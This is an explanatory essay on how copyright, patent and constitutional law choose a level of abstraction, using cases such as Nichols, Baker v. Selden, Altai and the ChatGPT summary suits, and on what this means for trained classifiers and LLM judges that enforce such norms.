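# Can learned classifiers enforce norms that depend on choosing the right level of abstraction?

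## What is a norm that depends on the level of abstraction?

A norm depends on the level of abstraction when people have to decide how much detail to keep in a description of some conduct before they can tell whether the conduct breaks the norm. Copyright is the best documented example. It gives authors control over how they express an idea but leaves the idea itself free for everyone to use, and US courts have argued since at least 1930 about where to draw the line between the two. Companies now enforce copyright and many other norms with learned classifiers, which are programs that sort cases based on past examples or a written instruction. They use similar programs to check what AI systems do. These programs also have to choose the right level of abstraction.

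### One story, four descriptions

In the story "Forty Grams", Ines takes over her father's fish shop and finds that his scale reads heavy, so for thirty years he charged everyone for fish they never got. She tells nobody and starts slipping extra fish into the parcels. The shop is nearly bankrupt when a retired teacher tells her that the whole street had always known.

| Level | What the description keeps | What "do not copy this story" forbids |
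|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact sentences | "The scale was out by forty grams, and had been since before Ines was born", and so on to the last line | Reprinting the text |
| 2. Detailed scenes | On the night of the funeral Ines tests the scale with a bag of sugar. She hides a herring in each parcel. The wholesaler stops her credit on a Friday. The teacher puts an unopened parcel back on the counter and tells her. | Also a retelling in new words, set in a cheese shop, with the sugar, the hidden extras, the Friday and the returned parcel all in place |
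| 3. Plot outline | A child inherits a business, discovers that the dead parent cheated the customers, secretly repays them almost to ruin, and learns that they knew | Also a film about a pharmacist's son whose father watered down the medicines |
| 4. Theme | Children pay for what their parents did | Also a good part of Greek tragedy |

For a copier who takes the whole story, each ban in the table includes the ones above it, so the only question is how far down the table the norm extends. The norm's wording doesn't determine this, because "copy" and "story" make sense in all four rows. Ines's author and the writer of the cheese-shop version could agree about every sentence and event in both texts and still disagree about whether anyone had copied.

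### Idea and expression

Copyright law protects an author's expression, which is the particular way the author worked out an idea, but anyone may reuse the idea itself. Under section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, copyright in an original work never extends to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the work describes, explains, illustrates or embodies it. According to the 1976 House report printed beneath the section, Congress meant to restate the existing distinction without changing its scope.

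That settles the two ends of the table, since anyone may use the theme of "Forty Grams" but not its sentences. It helps much less with the pharmacist film, because the section contains no test for when a plot is general enough to count as an idea. The matching model jury instruction has no such test either. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), which trial judges in the western states can read to jurors, states only that copyright covers the expression of an idea and never the underlying idea.

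Copyright law has to draw its line somewhere between a work's exact words and its themes. If it protected only the words, a thief could escape liability by changing a few in every line. Protecting themes would let the first person to write about a dishonest parent stop everyone else from doing so. Hand (1930) gave both reasons in a single paragraph of *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, the appeals opinion that most later courts start from, and described the levels in between as "patterns of increasing generality".

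An older case, the Supreme Court's 1879 decision in Baker v. Selden, reprinted in Open Casebook's *What is Protected?*, shows how much can depend on the description. Charles Selden had published a book explaining a new bookkeeping system, with ruled forms that fitted a day's, a week's or a month's business onto one page or two facing pages. Baker made account books that worked in much the same way but arranged the columns differently and used different headings. Justice Bradley reasoned that if Selden owned the system, Baker could hardly deny infringing it, and that if the system was open to the public, Selden could hardly complain that Baker had copied his book. Baker's account books are the same in both halves of that argument, which differ only in what they take Selden to have made.

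The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation and that anybody could use the system. Part of its reason was that a monopoly over a method is a matter for patents, which the Patent Office grants only after examining the invention. So the choice of level followed from the purpose of copyright and could not have been made by examining the ruled columns alone.

### The same structure in patents and constitutional rights

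Patent law bars patents on "abstract ideas", and whether an invention falls under that bar depends heavily on how generally the judge describes the invention. Courts read this exception into the statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank Int'l* (2014). Justice Thomas conceded in that case that a careless reading of the exception could "swallow all of patent law", since every invention rests on something abstract at some level (quoted in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Rules Alice Software Claims Patent Ineligible*, 2014).

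Two recent disputes had opposite outcomes. In the first, USAA, a financial company, held patents on depositing a check by phone. One claim, set out in the Federal Circuit's *Petition Appendix* (2026), describes a system that looks for errors before the phone submits the check, confirms that the deposit can go ahead after software has read the text in the photo, and has a bank computer update the balance. The trial judge did not find this abstract, but the appeals court did, describing the claims as the idea of "depositing a check", as quoted in PNC Bank's *Brief in Opposition* (2026). In the table's terms, the claim is written at level two and the court read it at roughly level four. USAA protested that the lower courts had "no principled way" of deciding what an abstract idea is. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 18 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On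 USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026), which reported that the verdicts based on the patents totaled $222.9 million.

Seventeen days later, in *Ollnova Technologies Ltd. v. Ecobee Technologies ULC* (2026), the Federal Circuit rejected a more abstract description of a patent. The patent covers a way of gathering messages from several devices into one update and resending it until an acknowledgement arrives. Ecobee, the defendant, compared this to a friend who calls when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. The judges found that description too abstract and "untethered from the language of the claims", the National Law Review reports, and they upheld the patent against the abstract-idea challenge. The two rulings may well be consistent, since the claims differ, but in both cases the description the court accepted largely decided the outcome.

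Constitutional lawyers face the same problem when they choose the level of generality at which to describe a right. In Michael H. v. Gerald D. (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a man who had fathered a daughter with another man's wife. California law treated the husband as the father. Justice Scalia asked whether American tradition had protected the rights of "an adulterous natural father" and found that it had not. Justice Brennan, in dissent, asked about "parenthood", which tradition had protected far more. Scalia asked why Brennan had stopped there rather than moving on to "family relationships" or "emotional attachments in general". In a footnote, Scalia proposed using the most specific level at which a relevant tradition exists. Two justices who otherwise agreed with him refused to join that footnote.

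The obvious fix, always taking the most specific description, fails for copyright, whatever its merit in constitutional law. Applied to "Forty Grams", it selects level one, where the cheese-shop version doesn't infringe and copyright gives no useful protection.

It may not do much in constitutional law either. Siegel (2025), in *The Levels-of-Generality Game*, argues that changing the level "can be outcome-determinative" and that judges express their values through the choice while presenting it as a finding about the past. One of her examples is United States v. Rahimi (2024), which concerned a law disarming people under domestic-violence restraining orders. The lower court compared the law with particular old statutes and struck it down. The Supreme Court moved up a level, to the principles behind those statutes, and upheld it.

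The justices split over the level of abstraction again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026). Hawaii had banned carrying guns onto private property open to the public without the owner's express consent, and cited colonial laws as precedent. The majority read most of those laws as aimed at unauthorized hunting and ruled against Hawaii. Justice Kagan read them as aimed at the harm "someone with a gun can cause on another person's property", and would have let the ban stand. *Reading Laws, Not Minds* (2026), an essay on these cases, proposes that judges use the level at which an ordinary person would have understood the old law, and predicts that this level will usually be fairly high. Judges would still have to infer the level, because they can't ask the ordinary readers of a Pennsylvania statute of 1721 how they understood it.

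### Rules and standards

Legal theorists sort norms into rules and standards. The content of a rule is set before a case arises, such as a ban on uploads that contain more than 15 seconds of another person's recording. With a standard, such as copyright's requirement that a copy be "substantially similar" to the original, the decision-maker settles the content while applying it.

Norms that depend on the level of abstraction are usually standards, but many standards don't require choosing a level. The California judge in Michael H. also had to decide whether visits from Michael were in the child's best interests. That question is vague and hard, and two good judges might answer it differently, but they would be weighing the same facts about the same child. Judges applying "do not copy this story" may disagree about what counts as the story. The 15-second limit avoids this problem because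 its drafter chose the lowest level in advance and accepted that a hummed version of the tune would get through.

### What a detector does

A detector is a classifier that labels conduct as a violation or not. In its simplest form, it measures properties of the case, called features, and combines them into a score. It flags the case if the score reaches a set value, called the threshold.

Suppose a detector for copies of "Forty Grams" uses three features, each running from 0 to 1: the share of word sequences in common (*w*), the share of matching scenes (*s*), and the closeness of one-sentence plot summaries (*p*). It computes the score *aw + bs + cp* and flags works that score above 0.5. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, and in this example they are the level of abstraction. Say the cheese-shop version measures 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95 on the three features, and the pharmacist film 0,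 0.1 and 0.9. The detector flags neither if all the weight is on words, only the cheese-shop version if it is all on scenes, and both if it is all on summaries.

Lowering the detector's threshold reduces false negatives (violations it misses) but increases false positives (non-violations it flags). It doesn't change the level of abstraction at which the detector works. To catch the cheese shop with the words-only detector, an engineer has to lower the threshold to 0.02, and the detector then also flags any memoir of a fish shop that happens to share a few stock phrases. The pharmacist film scores zero, so the detector can catch it only by flagging everything.

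Engineers seldom set such weights by hand. They collect examples, label each one "violation" or "no violation", and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the scores reproduce the labels as well as possible. Most real detectors are neural networks, which learn many features of their own, so the level of abstraction is harder to identify from those features than from *a*, *b* and *c*. In a trained detector, the level comes in large part from the labels. For example, whoever labeled the cheese-shop version a violation had already chosen the level in the second row of the table.

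The other way to build a detector is to skip the labelled cases, give a large language model the written norm and the two texts, and ask for a ruling. This is called an LLM judge. The wording of the norm leaves the level of abstraction open, so a model that receives the Ninth Circuit's instruction and the pharmacist film has to choose a level, as a juror would. It relies on whatever it absorbed in training about stories, copying and court decisions, unless the operator adds guidance or a few decided examples. So a trained detector can fail because its labels were poor or too few, and an LLM judge can fail because it chooses a level that the people who wrote the norm didn't have in mind. The first problem calls for better labels, and the second for a better text of the norm.

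### Why copyright makes a good record

Testing detectors on judgments of this kind requires cases in which a competent person chose a level of abstraction and explained the choice. Patent, constitutional and copyright law all have such cases, but in copyright the works the judge compared usually still exist. In *Schwarz v. Universal Pictures Co*, a plagiarism suit over a film, Yankwich (1945) noted that he had read the scenario and that the film "was run in court". Where both works survive, a reader today can repeat the comparison and see whether the verdict looks right.

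The opinions also record how the judge described the works. In a 1980 suit over the Hindenburg airship disaster, which Open Casebook also reprints, Judge Kaufman summarized in turn A. A. Hoehling's factual account, a later and more literary book by Michael Mooney, and the screenplay of the Universal film, so a reader can see which details he kept and which he dropped. Two works with a verdict and a written reason are close to what an engineer would want in a labelled example. But the set of examples is skewed, because it holds only disputes that somebody thought worth a lawsuit and that the parties failed to settle. Most of the record sits in the middle two rows, since few people go to court over a word-for-word reprint or a shared theme.

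## How do courts separate an idea from its expression?

US judges mainly decide whether a copier took an author's expression or only the idea in one of two ways. They can compare the two works as wholes and judge by the overall impression, or they can break the works into parts, set aside whatever anyone may use, and compare the rest. Many courts now do some of both. Learned Hand, the New York appeals judge who wrote *Nichols*, contributed to both methods but much preferred judging by overall impression.

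### Two comedies about a mixed marriage

Anne Nichols, the plaintiff, wrote the hit play "Abie's Irish Rose". In the play, the only son of a Jewish merchant in New York has secretly married an Irish Catholic girl. He introduces her to his widowed father as Jewish and hides the marriage. The father, charmed, calls in a rabbi and prepares a wedding. The girl's father, equally strict about his own religion, arrives from California with a priest, expecting a Catholic groom, but he is too late for the wedding. Both fathers disown the couple. At Christmas a year later, each goes alone to see his grandchild, one with presents for a boy and the other with presents for a girl. They find twins, learn that each child will carry a grandparent's name, and make peace.

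Universal's film, "The Cohens and the Kellys", is about two poor neighboring families who hate each other, as do their dogs. The Jewish family's daughter secretly marries the Irish policeman's son. Her father then inherits a fortune, moves into a grand house and chases the boy away. When she has a baby, he disowns her. A lawyer tells him that the money belongs to the Irishman and offers to keep quiet in return for a share. The father refuses and walks through the rain to his enemy's house to give up the fortune. By the end of the evening, he is drunk and the two men are business partners.

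Hand assumed for the sake of argument that Universal had borrowed from the play, so the only question was whether it had borrowed too much. If a copier takes one scene or a stretch of dialogue, a judge can ask whether that piece is substantial. Hand found the question harder when the copier takes "an abstract of the whole". His series of increasingly general patterns may end with no more than the play's title, and copyright protection stops somewhere in that series. Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

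Hand first looked for the most detailed description that was true of both works, as his court had done in an earlier case about a play. The two shared only a short outline in which a Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, grandchildren arrive, and the fathers make up. He then held that nobody could own a pattern that general, any more than they could own the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*. A program could probably find the common description. But somebody must still judge whether that description is too abstract to own, and Hand gave no test for this.

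Hand treated characters the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were still in copyright, a writer who imitated Sir Toby Belch closely enough might infringe, but one who merely put a riotous knight into a household would not. The young lovers in *Abie's Irish Rose* were drawn in so little detail ("loving and fertile", in his words) that any playwright could use them. An author who gives a character less detail therefore gets less protection for it. Copying only a character's outline may be lawful whether or not the original author supplied more.

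### The table of emotions

Nichols submitted a systematic comparison of the four characters common to both works, the two fathers and the two lovers. It listed the emotions each one shows, and she offered the matches as proof of copying. Hand found the adjectives "so general as to be quite useless". Both Jewish fathers had "love" on their lists, but one is devoted to his son throughout, while the other feels something for his daughter only once, for a moment, after he has thrown out the man she loves. "Anger", "anxiety", "despondency" and "disgust" were also too general, because quite different events cause them in the two stories.

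This passage matters more for detectors than the line about the boundary, though it gets much less attention. Nichols's table is in effect a set of features. A detector that compared the works on those five emotions would report a near-perfect match, and raising its threshold wouldn't help, because whoever filled in the table had already left out the differences. Hand objected to the words she chose to describe what she was counting, not to the counting itself.

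His alternative is less satisfying, because he rejected one description as too general without putting another in its place. He wanted an approach "more ingenuous, more like that of a spectator", who relies on a whole impression of each character. He also wanted courts to stop hearing expert witnesses in such cases, because he thought a judge drawn into the intricacies of dramatic craft would be less likely to rely on his own reading.

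Hand was equally pessimistic about precedent. Once copyright extends past the literal text, he wrote, the whole matter is "at large", and he repeated another judge's remark that "the decisions cannot help much in a new case". The more than a dozen decisions he then cited did establish that a plot can be close enough to another plot to infringe. How close it has to be was "another matter", which he had to judge from the two works in front of him. If he was right, it would be hard to train a detector on decided cases, because each verdict would provide little information about any other pair of works.

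### How sceptical was Hand?

Thirty years later, Hand (1960) was, if anything, blunter in *Peter Pan Fabrics, Inc. v. Martin Weiner Corp*. He upheld an order that stopped a textile firm from copying a dress fabric called "Byzantium". He wrote that no principle can determine when an imitator has gone past the idea and borrowed its expression, and that decisions "must therefore inevitably be ad hoc".

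The two fabrics had the same general color and similar arches, scrolls and rows of symbols, though neither the figures nor their layout matched exactly. Hand found this similar enough to infringe because an ordinary observer who wasn't looking for the differences would be inclined to overlook them. He also gave one piece of guidance that is missing from *Nichols*, which is that a judge should consider what the design is for and how closely people will look at it in use. People would see this cloth as part of a dress. The use of a work therefore helps set the level of detail for the comparison. This guidance is harder to apply to a novel, which people may read for the plot, the prose or the jokes.

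Marquette University Law School's *Learned Hand*, a blog essay on Hand's copyright opinions, argues that it is anachronistic to read his remarks as complaints that the test is unworkable, though lawyers often quote them that way. According to the essay, Hand thought a good judge could compare two works reliably without being able to explain how, and he saw the test's vagueness as a sign that the task suited judicial discretion. The essay's evidence is the tone of the opinions. In *Nichols*, right after conceding that any line will seem arbitrary, Hand wrote that the court had "no question on which side of the line this case falls". In two early music cases, he picked out the similar passages himself and found infringement.

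The essay is persuasive about Hand's state of mind, but it doesn't show that he was right to be confident. A judge who can't state his method gives nobody else a way to check it, and by the essay's own account, few people now celebrate this view of judging. The two readings have different consequences for automation. If the boundary is arbitrary, a detector has nothing to learn. If judges share a skill that they can't put into words, nobody can write the norm out for an LLM judge, but a detector might still learn it from enough verdicts.

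### The three steps of Altai

In 1992 the Second Circuit, Hand's old court, tried to replace the impression with a procedure, at least for software, in *Computer Associates v. Altai*. The programmer Claude Arney had left Computer Associates for Altai in 1984, taking with him the source code of ADAPTER, the part of Computer Associates' job-scheduling program that let it run on several IBM operating systems. He used it to write a similar component called OSCAR, and about 30 percent of OSCAR version 3.4 came from ADAPTER.

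Altai's managers learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. They locked Arney's copy away, kept him off the project and gave eight other programmers a description of the services the component had to provide. The rewrite took about six months. The trial judge awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4, and Altai accepted that. The appeal was about the rewritten version, OSCAR 3.5, which shared almost no code with ADAPTER but did the same job. To win, Computer Associates had to show that its copyright covered its program's structure as well as the text.

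An earlier appeals decision, *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), would have helped Computer Associates. In that case, the Third Circuit held that the idea of a program is its overall purpose, which was running a dental laboratory, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. In the fish-shop example, this would put the boundary just below the theme and protect nearly everything under it. Judge John Walker, writing for the court in *Altai*, rejected this approach because a program consists of many smaller routines, each with its own idea. He replaced it with a three-step test.

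**Abstraction.** The judge works backward from the code to the program's purpose and writes down the program's structure at each level. Walker took this directly from Hand's series. The trial judge had used five levels: object code (the version a machine runs), source code (the version programmers write), parameter lists (the information that parts of the program pass to one another), the services the program needs from the operating system, and a general outline.

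**Filtration.** At each level the judge removes whatever copyright doesn't protect. In *Altai* that meant three kinds of material.

- *Elements dictated by efficiency.* If only one or a few designs do the job efficiently, the programmer's choice among them is free to all. Sprigman and Hedrick (2019), in *The Filtration Problem in Copyright's 'Substantial Similarity' Infringement Test*, describe the general principle, which lawyers call merger: expression that is one of very few ways to state an idea counts as part of the idea.
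- *Elements dictated from outside.* These include the hardware's specifications, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the industry that uses the program, and ordinary programming practice.
- *Elements already in the public domain.*

**Comparison.** Walker called what remains the "golden nugget". The judge looks at whether the defendant copied any of it and at how much the copied part matters to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

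Computer Associates lost at every level of abstraction, so Altai could keep selling OSCAR 3.5. The rewritten code was new. A few parameter lists and macros (short reusable pieces of code) resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but too few to matter, and the rest were in the public domain or followed from the program's function. The operating system and the scheduling program determined which services both components called on. The general outline was so simple that anyone familiar with the task would have arrived at it.

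This is much easier to audit than an impression, because a reader who disagrees can point to the level, and the item on the list, where the judge went wrong. Walker also let judges use experts, which Hand had advised against. He sensibly reasoned that a lay observer gets no impression from a page of code.

### The first cut

The abstraction step is the weak part of the test. Walker didn't specify how many levels a judge should find or how finely to divide each one, and filtration can only remove the parts that the judge has written down.

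In "Forty Grams", what gets filtered out depends on how much detail the judge includes in each entry on the list. A judge who lists the sugar scene as "the heir tests the scale" will filter it out, because a story about a false scale needs somebody to discover that it is false. If the entry adds "with a bag of sugar on the night of the funeral", the judge will keep it, because nothing in the premise calls for sugar or for that particular night. The filter is applied correctly in both cases. But if all the entries are short, there may be nothing left to compare with the cheese-shop version, and if they are long, that version looks like a plain copy.

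Courts have split this way over real programs. In *Lotus v. Borland*, Borland had copied the 469 menu commands of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet so that Lotus users could switch without losing the shortcuts they had written. The trial judge saw the menus as one of many arrangements Lotus could have chosen, and found infringement. In 1995 the First Circuit reversed, because it saw the menus as a method of operating the program, comparable to the buttons on a video recorder. It criticized *Altai* on the ground that breaking a menu tree into single words and filtering them hides the earlier question of whether anyone can own a menu tree at all. The Supreme Court divided four to four, which left the First Circuit's ruling in place.

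Oracle sued Google for copying about 11,500 lines of declarations from the Java programming platform. These lines name each prewritten function and organize the functions into groups. The trial judge treated the arrangement as a system of commands that anyone was free to use. The Federal Circuit treated it as a set of naming and organizing choices that could have been made differently, and held in 2014 that copyright protected it. In 2021 the Supreme Court left that question undecided and ruled for Google on fair use, a defense that allows some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, its amount and its effect on the market.

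The division isn't arbitrary, since the First Circuit had good reasons to care about users who had already learned the menus, and the Federal Circuit had reasons to care about what Java's designers were free to choose. But those reasons shaped how the courts described each program, before any filtering. An automated version of *Altai* would have the same problem, because whoever wrote the program that breaks up the works would settle many of the cases.

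### What jurors do

The *Altai* test suits a judge who can consult an expert. But most copyright trials are jury trials, as Sprigman and Hedrick point out, and jurors usually apply some form of the ordinary observer test from Hand's opinion in *Peter Pan*. They decide whether an ordinary observer would overlook the differences between the two works and find their appeal the same.

Its place in the law owes a lot to *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 case about popular songs. Judge Jerome Frank, with Hand on the panel, split the inquiry into whether the defendant had copied at all and, if so, whether he had taken so much of what pleases lay listeners that the taking was wrongful. Frank gave the second question to the jury and said almost nothing about how to answer it. According to Marquette University Law School's essay, the judges' correspondence indicates that the two-part framework was Hand's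 idea, but the essay finds no sign that he shared Frank's faith in jurors.

Frank's choice makes sense if the harm of copying is lost sales, because the people who would buy the song can best judge whether the copy would replace it. It makes much less sense if the aim is to protect only the author's expression. Listeners don't separate the protected parts of a song from the unprotected ones, and they may like a copy because it uses the same unprotected material.

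Courts have tried to repair this. In New York, when a work mixes protected and unprotected elements, as nearly all works do, judges apply a "more discerning" observer test and count only similarities in the protected elements. The Ninth Circuit divides the work between judge and jury:

- In the *extrinsic test* the judge, usually before trial, identifies the unprotected elements, disregards them, and decides whether a reasonable jury could find the rest substantially similar. Experts may testify, and the judge may dissect the works.
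- In the *intrinsic test* the jurors respond as lay people to the "total concept and feel" of the two works. They hear no experts on the point and do no dissecting.

The Ninth Circuit originally described the extrinsic test as a test for similarity of ideas. That was a mistake, because taking an idea doesn't infringe copyright, and the court corrected it in *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990). The phrase "total concept and feel" has a similar problem, because section 102(b) excludes concepts from copyright protection.

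Sprigman and Hedrick argue that the repairs don't work. The extrinsic test stops a case only when no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, so a judge who has set aside nine similarities out of ten may still have to send the case to a jury. The jurors then look at the whole works, including everything the judge set aside. Sprigman and Hedrick's example is a pair of blues songs in the same key with similar walking bass lines. Such bass lines are common in blues, so nobody owns them. To apply the law, jurors would have to know that, pick the bass line out of each recording, and then, in the article's word, "un-hear" it when they judge the songs. Sprigman and Hedrick therefore expect juries to protect too much, and they doubt that better instructions would fully fix the problem. Their argument rests on how the procedure works, and a count of verdicts would strengthen it. Some judges share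 the worry. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that concurring opinions in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a dispute over a tattoo, "sharply questioned" the intrinsic test.

Judges who compare the works themselves also use the language of feel, but they can filter out unprotected elements as they go. In a recent case, a novelist whose unpublished book had gone through many drafts sued over *Crave*, a series of young-adult fantasy romances. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case after reading some 6,000 pages of the genre, the SDNY Blog reports. She explained that nobody owns the story of lovers from opposing factions who end up dead, although *Romeo and Juliet* and *West Side Story* are each specific expressions of it. She attributed many of the overlaps to staples of the genre, some of which also appear in *Twilight*. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Freeman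 v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), she compared theme, setting, characters, plot, sequence, pace and total concept and feel, and used expert testimony only to identify common tropes.

She also had to decide what counted as the plaintiff's work. The plaintiff wanted to combine all the drafts, but she considered only several of the early ones together, because they followed a common story template, and analyzed the 2016 draft separately because it differed so much. A detector would also need the work to be defined before it could compare anything, and identifying a "common story template" already requires choosing a level of abstraction.

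| Test | Who usually applies it | What they set aside first | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand's series of abstractions | A judge | Nothing | Whether the most detailed description common to both works is too general to own |
| *Altai* | A judge, with an expert | Elements due to efficiency, outside constraints or the public domain | How to divide the program, and how much the copied remainder matters |
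| Ordinary observer | A jury | Nothing | Whether a lay person would overlook the differences |
| More discerning observer | A judge or jury | Unprotected elements | Which elements those are, and how similar the works feel without them |
| Extrinsic test | A judge, with experts | Unprotected elements | Whether a reasonable jury could find the remainder similar |
| Intrinsic test | A jury | Nothing | Whether the "total concept and feel" is the same |

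Every test in the table requires someone to choose a level of abstraction. Under *Altai* and the extrinsic test, that choice appears in a list of elements that the losing side can challenge on appeal. Under the ordinary observer and intrinsic tests, jurors make the choice in their heads and report only a verdict. Those verdicts are poor labels for training a detector, because a juror swayed by an unprotected bass line and one swayed by a stolen melody produce the same label.

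### Chatbot summaries of novels and news

A chatbot's summary of a book is almost exactly what Hand found troublesome, an abstract of the whole that keeps few or none of the original sentences. New York judges have started to rule on such summaries, and their rulings so far have depended on what the chatbot summarized.

The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, complained that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot produced detailed summaries of its articles, often as bullet points. In the first ruling, in April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) permanently dismissed that claim. Judge Sidney Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. They shared facts with the articles, but anyone may repeat facts in a different arrangement and different words. He held that the summaries were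 not substantially similar to the articles as a matter of law, so the claim never reached a jury.

On 27 October 2025 the same judge, Stein, refused to dismiss a similar claim from novelists. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about books by George R. R. Martin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). One summarized *A Game of Thrones*, and Stein found that it conveyed the novel's tone and feel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). He applied the "more discerning observer" test and added that he would have reached the same conclusion under the ordinary observer test. OpenAI pointed to his April ruling, but he answered in a footnote that the news summaries in that case had repeated only elements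 that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts.

The two rulings are consistent because a reporter doesn't invent the events in an article, while Martin did invent the events in his novel. A summary that keeps the events but not the sentences therefore drops most of what the reporter could own, but keeps much of what is Martin's. This means a plot outline can be free to use when it comes from a news article and at least partly protected when it comes from a novel. A detector with fixed weights for words, scenes and plot would get one of these cases wrong. It would have to identify the kind of work before it could use the right level of abstraction.

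Critics think Stein drew the line for fiction far too high. Matthew Sag (2025), a law professor, called the ruling a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between idea and expression, in a post quoted in Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*. The ChatGPT summary condenses a 694-page novel into about 580 words. Wikipedia's plot summary of the same book has about 800 words and covers much of the same material, so by Sag's reasoning thousands of encyclopedia entries are now at risk. He also objected to Stein's precedents. One of them, *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993), concerned a 128-page guide to a television series. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Twin Peaks Prods., Inc. v. Publ'ns Int'l, Ltd*, describes a whole chapter of the guide that retold the plots of eight episodes in detail. Stein himself had called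 the ChatGPT summaries "admittedly less detailed".

Sag is right about the gap in detail, but *Nichols* doesn't settle whether the ChatGPT summary infringes. The pattern that Hand said anyone could use had four events and no names. The summary is far more specific, and includes Ned Stark's execution, Jon Snow's time at the Wall, and Daenerys Targaryen's marriage and dragons. But Hand's own outline of "Abie's Irish Rose" in the opinion is nearly 500 words long and mentions details like the twins and the Christmas presents, and nobody thinks he infringed Nichols's copyright by writing it. The natural explanation is that fair use would have protected him. That wouldn't satisfy Sag, who objects to making everyone who summarizes a novel depend on a defense.

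At that stage, Stein had only to decide whether a reasonable jury could find infringement, and he wrote that there was "no doubt" one could. Techdirt overstated this when it reported a ruling that such summaries are "very likely infringing", which is Sag's reading of what the opinion implies. Stein left fair use for later. He also noted that most of the other outputs in the case were significantly less detailed than the two he discussed, according to *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, a post on the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

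In a second New York case over news, Judge McMahon, the judge in the *Crave* case, let a group of publishers proceed on 13 November 2025 against the AI company Cohere over what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere argued that its model put "abstracted facts into new and original sentences", but McMahon answered that the outputs pasted in entire paragraphs. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that of the 75 examples the publishers had attached, 50 were word-for-word copies of articles and the other 25 mixed verbatim passages with close paraphrase. Her ruling therefore concerns the lowest level of abstraction and gives little guidance on summaries that keep only the facts. In December 2025 Stein let further claims over AI outputs go ahead in a case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, as Sookman reports in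 *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*.

The novelists' case is now waiting for a decision on fair use. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide that question and related claims without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends the summaries in one sentence, arguing that they are no different from what anyone can read free online. It adds that at most seven in ten million ChatGPT conversations reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books.

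The authors seek rulings on the downloading of their books, on training and on distribution. Here too, the two sides describe the same conduct at different levels of abstraction. OpenAI's lawyers write that training extracts "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns" about language. According to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), training encodes word choice, turns of phrase and characters.

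The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that both sides had finished their briefs by late November and that Stein still has to schedule a hearing. If he finds that fair use covers the summaries as well as the training, no jury in this case will have to decide whether a 580-word summary of *A Game of Thrones* copied Martin's expression or only his ideas.

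## How consistently do judges and jurors draw the line?

Nobody knows how often two juries would reach the same verdict on the same pair of works, because courts almost never put one dispute to two juries. Indirect evidence suggests they would disagree fairly often in close cases. Researchers have tallied the kinds of reasoning judges use in a thousand opinions and have asked ordinary people to rate pairs of images. In a recent lawsuit, a jury and two appeals judges reached opposite conclusions about the same tattoo. Such disagreement is a problem for detectors trained or tested on verdicts, because their engineers treat each verdict as the correct answer.

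### A thousand opinions

The largest count is by the law professor Clark Asay. For *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (2022), he searched the legal database Westlaw and found 6,368 federal cases from 1978 to April 2020 that mentioned copyright infringement and substantial similarity. His team read a random 2,070 of them and found 974 cases, containing 1,005 opinions, that decided whether works were substantially similar. He estimates that this is a third of all such opinions on Westlaw. At least two people separately coded each opinion for the tests the judge used, the limits on copyright the judge discussed and who won, and then resolved their differences.

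The judges had no common method for deciding whether a defendant had taken too much protected material. The most common test, the ordinary observer test, appeared in only 28 percent of the opinions that decided this question. The Ninth Circuit's extrinsic and intrinsic tests appeared in 24 percent, "total concept and feel" in 21 percent and *Altai*'s three-step test in 11 percent. Nearly a quarter of the opinions applied no specific test. Of the opinions that did, 65 percent combined two or more, and a few used seven or eight. Even courts in the Second Circuit, which decided *Altai*, clearly applied its test in only about 3 percent of their opinions.

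Some of this variety may be only in wording. Asay counted "ordinary observer" and "ordinary reasonable person" as separate tests because he assumes that judges choose their words with care, though he accepts that the phrases sometimes mean the same thing. Different tests can also lead to the same answer. So the count shows that judges describe the task in different ways, but not that they would decide the same case differently.

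Plaintiffs won on this question in about 49 percent of opinions and defendants in about 55 percent. Both sides can win, for example when a judge denies both of their motions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the judge discussed at least one limit on copyright, such as the rule that nobody owns ideas or stock scenes. Judges did so in 63 percent of opinions, and defendants won about 68 percent of those. When the judge mentioned no limit, plaintiffs won about 67 percent.

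Asay suggests that a key to winning is getting the court to engage with these limits, or to ignore them. He also warns that judges may discuss limits mainly in cases where the limits help the defendant anyway. A judge may also decide for the defendant first and then write about limits because an opinion has to give reasons.

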